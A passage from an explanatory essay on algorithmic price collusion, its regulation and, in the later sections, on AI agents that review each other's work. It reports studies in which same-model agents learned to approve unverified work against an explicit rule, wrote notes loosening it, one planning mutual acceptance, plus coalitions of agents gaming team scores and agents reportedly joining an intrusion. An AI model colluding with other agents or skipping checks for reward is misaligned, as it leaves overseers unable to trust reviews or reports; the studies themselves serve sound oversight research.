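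A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking of collusion. Both versions had the same reward, long-run profit, so the result depends on wording that the designer might consider harmless, much as the Q-learning results depend on a learning rate.

Fish and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the models' written plans. Models with the cautious instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars, though only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Across 3,024 tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039 on a product that cost 1. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's earlier insights each time, which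 could have affected prices by itself but can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

This is good evidence that a written worry about price wars can raise a model's price. The evidence that the models punished each other is weaker. With the cautious instructions, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was only about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the exploratory instructions, the figure was about 0.2 cents, barely distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with punishment, and it is, but a response that small would do little to make a price cut unprofitable. They also report that their main pricing results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

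### Markets with different language models

Rival shops may well buy their software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this case in a market of four sellers, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used inexpensive models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, with instructions adapted from the cautious version used by Fish and colleagues. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods of each run. The index is based on profit, and a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

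| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
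| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted far above the monopoly price, and many buyers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to open with, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. Like the two booksellers with the $23.7 million book, these sellers were worse off, and their customers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

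Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. The index seemed to be higher when Gemini was present, and Claude seemed to lower it when Gemini was absent. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, most of these effects were too uncertain to rely on individually. The clearest effect was in markets with one of each model, which had a lower index than the average single-model market.

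In a mixed market, a seller that undercut the high price earned more than the one that kept it. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all its markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price in the period following a new undercut only 22 percent of the time. Claude did so 18 percent of the time. Quick retaliation is therefore unlikely to explain the high prices in these markets.

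A seller that cared only about its own profit would have done better with DeepSeek than with Gemini in that market. But if the Gemini sellers had also switched, no seller would have kept the price high, and the profit index in the all-DeepSeek markets was only 0.24. The ranking of these models may not last, since Lee tested one set of instructions and providers replace their models every few months.

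## Pricing algorithms in real markets and before the law

Retailers already have a wide choice of pricing software. According to a count cited in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, more than 130 companies offered a total of 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. If prices rise after competing shops adopt such software, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Learned tacit collusion: each program learns from experience that a price cut doesn't pay, because rivals respond to it.
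- A shared vendor or shared data: competitors use the same company's software, perhaps with one another's confidential records.
- Simple rules that follow rivals: a program automatically reacts to a rival's price, so the rival has less to gain from a cut.
- Better demand forecasts: the software works out when customers will pay more, which would also help a shop with no competitors.

The difference matters in court. Competition law usually requires an agreement, and only a shared vendor or shared data comes close to one.

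### Finding the software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, and drivers can see the prices in apps. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to study how competition changed.

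Stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method. For each station, the researchers looked for the week in which each of four measures changed most sharply: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to competitors, and its reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the sharp changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

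Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a head office often helps its stations pay for new technology. This removes the effect of differences between managers, but it would not remove the effect of a brand changing its whole pricing strategy in the same year.

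### Higher margins only where every rival adopted

Clark and Ershov report that adopting a pricing algorithm raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 percent on average. The rise came from stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did.

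That last figure has varied. For markets with two stations, it was 28 percent in a 2020 version, which Hammond and colleagues quote, and 38 percent in a 2021 draft. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent for markets with two or three stations. Every version reports an increase. In the 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues put it at 3.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.60 to the station's margin on a 50-litre tank.

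Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this pattern. They should have helped stations with no competitors, but in the draft's analysis those stations' average margins did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell. Better forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted an algorithm when its competitors did not, but apparently they didn't.

Learned tacit collusion fits the evidence better. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Once both had adopted, each station was more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains few customers by cutting its price if its rival matches every cut within minutes.

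If the programs learned this, they learned it much faster than the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues, which needed at least 400,000 periods. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year. But the commercial programs had a head start, because they trained on historical records before they set any prices.

A programmer could also have produced the same behaviour with a single rule to match every price cut immediately. The year-long delay counts somewhat against this explanation, unless stations adjusted their settings gradually. The study also does not show which company's software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If two rival stations used the same program, its vendor might have helped align their prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey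 which stations use which software, since this would affect how the authorities should respond.

The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market. It makes demand forecasting an unlikely cause but does not distinguish among the other three explanations.

### Fast sellers and slow sellers

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) show how prices can rise even when the algorithms don't learn and the sellers don't share a software vendor. They studied large online retailers that sold the same allergy medicines. Some of the retailers could change their prices every hour, and others only once a day or once a week.

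In the earlier example of a seller that ignores its rival's price, sales were 100 − 10p + 5r, with p for the seller's own price and r for its rival's. At the competitive price of 6.67, each seller earns 444. If one seller sets its price for the week and the other's software responds within the hour with whatever price earns it the most, the fast seller charges 5 plus a quarter of the slow seller's price. When the slow seller cuts its price by 1, it gains 8.75 sales instead of 10, because the fast seller also cuts by 0.25. Since a price cut gains fewer sales, the slow seller charges 7.14, and the fast seller responds with 6.79. The slow seller earns 446 and the fast one 460, and customers of both pay more.

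In this example, neither seller punishes the other, and the faster seller's software only searches for that seller's best price. Brown and MacKay estimated that such differences in pricing speed raised prices at the retailers they studied by about 5 percent, compared with a market where all sellers set prices simultaneously. The estimate comes from a model of the market because nobody observed these retailers competing at equal speed.

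Leon Musolff's 2022 research on Amazon sellers describes a more deliberate use of simple rules. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), he found that repricing programs move through cycles that induce competitors to raise their prices. Suppose two sellers' programs undercut each other by ten cents at a time until they reach $22, the minimum for both. One program then jumps to $30. The other is set to stay ten cents below its rival, so it rises to $29.90, and the undercutting starts again. If the price falls steadily in each cycle, it averages about $26.

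The second seller has not agreed to anything and may not know that its rival has exploited its rule. Lee's paper on mixed language models describes these patterns as consistent with tacit collusion, but the programs do not have to learn to produce them, since a person can choose the cycle from a menu of settings.

### Rent-setting software

Many competing American landlords have used software from RealPage, the country's largest provider of commercial software for setting rents in large blocks of flats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes how two RealPage products drew on competing landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

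Suppose a landlord with ten empty flats sees a rival advertise similar ones at $2,000 a month. The rival may be quietly offering new tenants a month free, so the landlord might cut its own rent to be safe. But if the landlord's pricing software has the rival's leases, and they show a nearly full building at $2,000, it may recommend holding the rent and waiting.

The government also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. In a hypothetical case, if the software let a recommended rent rise by up to 5 percent at a time but fall by no more than 2 percent, a maximum rise followed by a maximum fall would leave the rent about 3 percent higher, even if demand had returned to its original level.

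Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) produced the best-known academic estimate of the effect on rents. They found that landlords with pricing software adjusted rents more quickly, charging more than others in good times and less in bad times. They then tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by users of the same software maximising their combined profit. The second explanation fitted the rents better, with an estimated cost to tenants of about $25 per flat a month. Such estimates depend heavily on the model used, and in December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month for flats priced with such software.

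RealPage has blamed high rents on a housing shortage and has stressed that landlords can reject its recommendations. A shortage can explain why rents are high in a city, but not why landlords who use the software would price differently from neighbouring landlords who don't. The freedom to reject recommendations is a better objection, because the software can't align rents that landlords set themselves. How much it matters depends on how often landlords rejected the recommendations.

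The test is also limited to choosing between the models that researchers include. Baek and colleagues simulated the Boston rental market using Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model, and found that independent sellers reached high prices because their software did not account for rivals. Rents could therefore look coordinated even if sellers shared no data. In RealPage's case, the government did not have to infer data sharing from rents, since it could examine how the products worked.

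### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two shops that buy different learning programs and leave them running have made no such agreement, even if the programs reach the monopoly price. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break competition law in most countries.

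Competition law clearly applies when people agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, which sold posters on Amazon, £163,371. Trod and a competitor had agreed not to undercut each other and had set their repricing software accordingly.

Cases in which competitors use the same vendor are harder. In a hub-and-spoke cartel, competitors coordinate through a company in the middle instead of directly. The European Union's Court of Justice considered such a case in 2016, involving Eturas, a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. Its operator had sent the agencies a message announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the scheme unless they had distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting.

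Competitors do not break antitrust law merely by using the same pricing software. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that did so, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in August 2025. The guests had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court found that each hotel's licence for the software did not by itself restrain trade.

In the RealPage case, the Justice Department alleged one kind of agreement to share confidential data and use it to set rents, and another to use software that landlords knew would align their prices. It quoted RealPage and its customers as saying that a rising tide raises all ships. The second allegation goes further because it treats separate licences as an agreement between competitors. No court ruled on that theory because RealPage settled before trial.

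Even if the law did not require an agreement, a court might struggle to decide which firm to blame. In Lee's simulated markets, the sellers whose high opening prices raised prices across the market earned less than those that followed at slightly lower prices. A rule that punished whoever raised the price first would miss the sellers that gained most.

### The RealPage settlement

The government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies in January 2025. RealPage settled with the Justice Department that November. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The main terms concern what the software may use:

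- When it recommends a rent, it may generally use only the property owner's own records and public information.
- When RealPage trains its models, it may use other landlords' confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its existing models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state, and future ones trained on confidential data may not go below the national level.
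- Any limit on rent changes must be the same for rises as for falls, and each landlord must choose it individually.

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary.

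The landlords have been settling separately. Greystar, the largest, agreed to pay $50 million to renters in a class action. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that a judge approved LivCor's agreement to pay nine states $7 million in June 2026. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed that July, would forbid a third company, Willow Bridge, to agree with other landlords, even tacitly, on which pricing software to use. It would also bar Willow Bridge from using another vendor's software that rewards it for accepting recommendations.

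Critics of the RealPage settlement consider it too weak. One told Common Dreams that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy" (*'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*). The law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as usual. The government maintains that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

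The terms should make a difference in the example of the ten empty flats, because the software could no longer see the rival's current leases. They would do little about the other possible causes of high prices. Competing landlords can still use the same program, which can still react to advertised rents. If it learned from those rents that rivals quickly retaliate against cuts, the data restrictions would not stop it from keeping rents high.

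### New state laws and European reviews

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits both using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

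New York's law applies only to housing but is stricter there. It targets software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords and recommends rents or lease terms, and it covers landlords who use such software knowingly or recklessly. RealPage challenged the law on free-speech grounds in November 2025.

Both laws target tools that competitors share. A shop that runs its own learning algorithm on public prices would probably fall outside both.

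European authorities have mostly relied on existing law and commissioned research. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for more monitoring and evidence. According to Clark and Ershov, it suggested that if the evidence came in, firms caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the law might extend to outside suppliers of the software. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2025 call for tenders from the European Commission on modern pricing and the risks of collusion, which suggests that the European Commission was still gathering evidence.

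### The case against new rules

Pricing software can make markets work better. Suppose a building has 100 flats and rents 90 of them at $2,000 a month, for a total of $180,000. At $1,900 it would rent 97, for $184,300. A manager who hates to lower the rent may leave the extra seven flats empty, while software that forecasts demand well would recommend the cut. The landlord would then earn more, seven more households would have homes, and the other tenants would pay less. Calder-Wang and Kim found that users of such software cut rents further in bad times, which suggests that this does happen.

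Better demand forecasts can make collusion harder. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019) showed that a seller who can predict an unusually busy week also knows when undercutting its rivals would be most profitable. This can break up coordination that would have survived with poorer forecasts, though in other markets better forecasts make coordination possible.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* reports evidence that prices might be lower when software sets both a seller's prices and its advertising bids. If rival programs learn to bid less against each other, each seller has lower costs to pass on to its customers.

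A general ban on reacting to rivals' prices would also do damage, because competition depends on such reactions. Customers want a shop to match a lower price across the street, even though matching that is quick and certain enough discourages shops from cutting prices first. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. But the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested lowered their prices both when a rival raised its price and when a rival cut it, so such a test might mistake a general reaction for a punishment.

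These arguments are strong against banning pricing software or making high prices illegal in themselves, but much weaker against limits on sharing confidential data. The landlord with ten empty flats can learn from its own vacancies that its rent is too high, without seeing a competitor's leases. Such limits do put owners of new buildings at some disadvantage, because they have few records of their own, but the RealPage settlement lets them use data from comparable buildings in a different metropolitan area.

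Such limits might have made little difference at the German petrol stations, because the government required them to publish their prices, which gave every pricing program an up-to-the-minute record of what its rivals charged. The government had introduced the rule partly because it was worried about tacit collusion, and it hoped that drivers would find the cheapest station.

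## When components that should check each other approve each other

An organisation can lose when an employee or program that is supposed to check another's work gains from approving bad work, much as customers lose when rival shops stop competing. Economists studied this problem among people long before companies began asking AI agents to review each other's code.

### A supervisor who can be bought

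*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal who can't watch the agent relies on the supervisor's reports. Tirole's examples include a shareholder, a manager and a worker, and a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

Suppose a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor tests a fixed number of them and reports how many failed. The principal can base pay on deliveries and on this report, but not on the true quality of the parts.

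If the principal can see and control every payment, it can get an honest report at little cost. It pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying. It pays the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. The principal then does as well as if it had tested the parts itself.

Hidden payments from the worker to the supervisor ruin this arrangement. A supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by not reporting a fault, so even a small bribe is enough. Tirole shows that the principal in this example would do better not to hire a supervisor. The result is less extreme if the principal can observe something related to quality, such as how many parts customers return, and tie the supervisor's pay to it.

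The principal could also pay the supervisor for each fault reported. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 10 to the worker. If the principal pays 8 for a report, the worker can offer the supervisor 9 to stay silent, and both gain. If the principal pays more than 10, the worker can't afford to match it. A smaller reward is enough when a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. If the worker pays in favours that are worth half their cost to the supervisor, any reward above 5 is enough. However, paying for reports may lead a supervisor who can forge evidence to report faults in good parts.

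Tirole says hidden payments usually take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their employees, so managers had trouble finding out what was happening in the workshops. Long relationships make favours easier to return. Tirole suggests this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil servants move between posts.

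A worker could also pay the supervisor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and find that the principal can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to produce information. An AI reviewer that approves work without looking at the evidence is more like this supervisor than one who finds a fault and hides it. Checking long records of an AI agent's work is often expensive, so designers may not be able to ignore the problem.

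### What software can use instead of money

Two programs can collude without one bribing the other if their designer has given them a shared reward. In the video app, for example, the quality checker shares a reward with the recommender and approves everything the recommender picks. The company can't fix this by offering the checker more than a bribe would, because the checker's incentive to approve comes from the company's own reward.

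Agents can also reward each other with approval. If two agents review each other and each needs the other's approval to score, a lenient review can lead to a lenient one in return. An agent that rejects its partner's work risks having its own work rejected, much as a seller that cuts its price risks a price war.

Agents that run on the same model may be able to collude without communicating. They share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one copy finds a reason to skip a check, the other will probably find it too.

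### Two agents and a log that never arrives

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied two agents that run on the same model and review each other's work. They used an environment built by Xinrui Shi and others, in which the agents interact for ten episodes. Each episode runs as follows:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and its tools keep a log of what it did.
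2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters in each message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Each agent learns whether its verdict was right and writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

The logs typically contain 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but five messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

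The reward favours breaking the rule. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, and their work is correct 87 percent of the time. Accepting work that has no log therefore earns 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. Two agents that accept each other's work average 17.4 points an episode, compared with 2.6 for two that follow the rule.

In the first episode, agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues later trained, never accepted without a log. They then usually learned that their rejections had been wrong. On average, an agent first broke the rule after two such corrections, and every agent had broken it by the sixth episode. Agents that earned points by breaking the rule did so again in the next episode 98 percent of the time.

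The agents' private notes help explain the change. One agent wrote that it should stop demanding a log that was impossible to send. In records from the original experiments by Shi and others, 98 of 100 agents running this model wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8 percent of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. The model's weights didn't change, so this is another case of a model exploiting a reward through the text in its context.

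A model may not break the rule even when doing so would earn it more reward. Across the ten models that Shi and others tested, both agents accepted without a log in 14 to 85 percent of episodes on the tasks that Luo and colleagues later used. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, though its work was correct 86 percent of the time, so its agents had almost the same incentive to break the rule as the others.

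### Why a penalty has to keep growing

A designer might respond by adding a penalty for approving bad work. Luo and colleagues analyse a reward that gives 1 point for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. If the other agent is right with probability p, the expected rewards without a log are

- accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- rejecting: (1 − p) − p

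Accepting yields a higher expected reward whenever the penalty λ is below (4p − 2)/(1 − p), so the penalty has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks.

| How often the other agent is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1 |
| 87 percent | about 11.4 |
| 95 percent | 36 |
| 99 percent | 196 |

Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 12 when the agents are right 87 percent of the time. Accepting without a log then earns −0.82 on average and rejecting earns −0.74, so following the rule earns slightly more. If the next version of the model is right 95 percent of the time, accepting earns 0.30 and rejecting earns −0.90. The agents now have a strong incentive to break the rule, even though nobody has changed the reward.

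Setting the penalty at 1,000 from the start would cover all these cases. But a few rare mistakes would then account for most of the variation in reward, which would make it harder for the model to learn anything else.

### A reward for having the evidence

The method that Luo and colleagues propose rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
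| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without a log, rejecting now always earns one point more than approving, however often the other agent is right. The agents still have a reason to obtain the log, because a correct verdict with it earns more than a rejection without it. A simple program checks whether the log has arrived by comparing it with the text of the messages, so an agent can't earn the reward by arguing that it had enough evidence.

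The agents never saw this reward. During training and testing, they received the same points and corrections as before, and Luo and colleagues used the new reward only to adjust the model's weights. The researchers also rewarded each part of an agent's behaviour separately. For example, a private note received the same reward as the agent's next verdict, while work on the agent's own task earned a reward if the answer was correct.

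The credit for task work mattered because the same weights do the work and review it. After four rounds of training, a version without this credit solved 80.8 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.7 percent for the full method. It was also worse at reviewing, with both agents breaking the rule in 25.0 percent of episodes instead of 8.3 percent.

After twelve rounds, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten sequences of ten episodes each, which they had kept out of training. Both agents accepted without a log in 1 of the 100 episodes, down from 65 before training. The share of tasks the agents solved hardly changed. The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

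Following the rule meant rejecting a lot of good work. Before training, the agents accepted 145 of the 200 pieces of work in this test, and 21 of those were faulty. After training, they accepted 11, of which one was faulty. They therefore rejected 20 more faulty pieces and 114 more good ones. A company in this position would be better off raising the message limit so that the logs fit.

Training had a smaller effect in a second setting, where the agents could send their complete logs. Once they had the complete log, the trained agents accepted work about 92 percent of the time, the same as before training. Acceptances without the complete log fell from 47.5 to 33.0 percent of all verdicts. Some of these followed a log that was nearly complete or formatted slightly differently. When such logs were counted as complete, the share fell from 35.0 percent before training to 21.0 percent after.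 Unsupported approval therefore nearly disappeared only in the setting where the evidence could never arrive.

The experiment also covers just one model, one basic rule and pairs of agents. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs evidence a program can verify, such as whether code has passed its tests. It would not suit a rule that reviewers may accept only sound arguments. The evidence also has to come through a channel the agents can't tamper with.

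### Collusion or sensible trust

Accepting the work of a usually reliable colleague may be good judgement, just as a doctor doesn't repeat every blood test from an excellent laboratory. The agents in this experiment received points for being right, and they were right more often when they accepted. The penalty formula can be read the same way, since there is less reason to risk rejecting good work when mistakes are rarer.

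One of the experiments supports this objection. Luo and colleagues paired untrained agents with trained ones, which nearly always rejected their work. The untrained agents still accepted without a log in 69.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when their partners were also untrained, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the agents had been trading approvals, the untrained ones should have approved less often when their partners stopped approving. Luo and colleagues also cite Joshua Cahyono (2026), who found that agents kept accepting unverified work after he replaced their partners and removed the incentive.

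However, the agents had instructions to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and they apparently understood the rule, since they followed it in the first episode. An operator who treated their approvals as a second opinion would also have learned nothing from them, like Tirole's principal with a bribed supervisor. Of the work that the untrained agents accepted, 14.5 percent was faulty, compared with 13 percent of all the work. The doctor's trust in the laboratory is different because nobody else relies on her to check its results.

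The only hint of a bargain comes from the one episode where both trained agents broke the rule. One agent had written a note planning to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". This is weak evidence, and nothing suggests that the agents punished each other for rejections, which economists' strict definition of collusion requires. They did collude in the looser sense, because both gained and the check stopped working.

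Untrained agents can approve each other's work without any agreement between them, because each accepts unverified work whether or not the other does. Moving supervisors around can break up an exchange of favours between people, but it would do little to stop these agents.

### Measuring what a coalition costs its team

Violations are easy to count when agents have one explicit rule, but many teams of agents have only a shared objective. *Colosseum*, a method by Nakamura and colleagues, measures how much a coalition lowers its team's score. It uses tasks such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software work and moving patients between hospital departments, where the researchers can calculate how every possible choice would have affected the score.

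Regret measures loss as the gap between an actual result and the best one available. For the whole team, it is the gap between the team's score and the best score it could have reached by cooperating. For a single agent, it is how much more the agent could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If the coalition's two members each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents each have a regret of 5, the coalition's advantage is 4.

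Nakamura and colleagues measure talk separately by having another language model score the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. They checked these scores against human judgements.

The main experiment compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. Some pairs had ordinary instructions to help the team, and others were told to maximise their own joint reward. The table gives the number of models, out of 19, for which each measure rose.

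| Instructions to the pair | Advantage rose | Score for talk rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the team | 11 | 2 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 | 15 |

With ordinary instructions, the pair often gained an advantage without sending messages that looked collusive. But a rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and 11 or more rises would occur about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that the private channel gave the pair more room to communicate, so some of the advantage could have come from the extra room rather than from secrecy.

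Instructions to favour the pair have a much clearer effect. Even then, models whose messages looked more collusive didn't tend to gain a larger advantage. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only messages would raise a false alarm about these agents and could miss others that gained an advantage while sounding cooperative. As with the secret tools that models accepted in games, willingness to collude doesn't mean that a model will succeed at it.

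Collusion may not show up in the team's score either. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to help themselves without lowering the overall result. When a coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, its members did well for themselves and the team's regret stayed about the same as without collusion. Coalitions of departments alone had fewer ways to influence the outcome and were less successful. When coalitions that included the supplies agent tried instead to lower the team's score, normalised regret rose from no more than 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.30.

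Auditors can use these measures only if they know in advance which agents might form a coalition. The tasks also end after one round of decisions, so they can't reveal whether agents gradually learn to skip a check, as the agents did in the study by Luo and colleagues.

Agents have also worked together against their operator's wishes outside such simulations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported this after OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part in a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

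### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A reviewer can also approve bad work because it can't see what is wrong. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of its changes. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of those mistakes, 2 percent of all changes get through with a serious mistake. If it shares most of the coding agent's blind spots and catches only 20 percent, that figure rises to 8 percent. Neither program gains from this, and a larger reward for finding mistakes won't help a reviewer that can't recognise them.

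Several studies from 2025 suggest that related language models share such weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and others, found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. *Preference Leakage*, by Dawei Li and others, found that judges favour models trained on text written by a model related to the judge, for instance one from the same family. The hiring experiments in which language models preferred CVs they had written themselves also support this.

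Using a reviewer from another company may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and others compared the answers of many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time on a question with four options. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

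Shared blind spots can't explain the unsupported approvals in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The agents didn't need to spot a subtle fault to tell whether they had received a complete log, and they applied the rule correctly until the feedback trained them not to.

A reviewer may approve faulty work because it has a bad incentive or because it can't detect the faults. In some systems, the cause may be hard to identify, because both problems produce a long list of approvals. An operator could test for the cause by putting known faults into some of the work and varying the reviewer's reward. If the reviewer finds the faults only when it is rewarded for finding them, the incentive is the problem. If it misses them whatever the reward, it probably can't detect them.

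## What a better design can and cannot fix

A reviewer that passes faulty work because of a bad incentive needs a better reward. Manheim quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as making a similar but broader diagnosis, that cases in which a system games its reward are "errors in specifying the objective, period". Manheim argues that failures between systems have a deeper cause, because any model a system relies on simplifies the other agents around it. If he is right, some failures will remain even when the reward is perfect.

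### The right goal with the wrong model

Russell was commenting on Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection of cases in which software meets its objective as written but not as the designer intended. Most are failures of a single agent, like the boat that circled for points, and his diagnosis fits them well.

Manheim starts from the limits of any model. Even Go has too many possible continuations for a player to examine them all, so people and machines both work from approximations. He also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and infers that control will be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the model. Other agents make this worse because they also form models and change their behaviour. Designers often treat that behaviour as random noise or assume that nobody is hostile.

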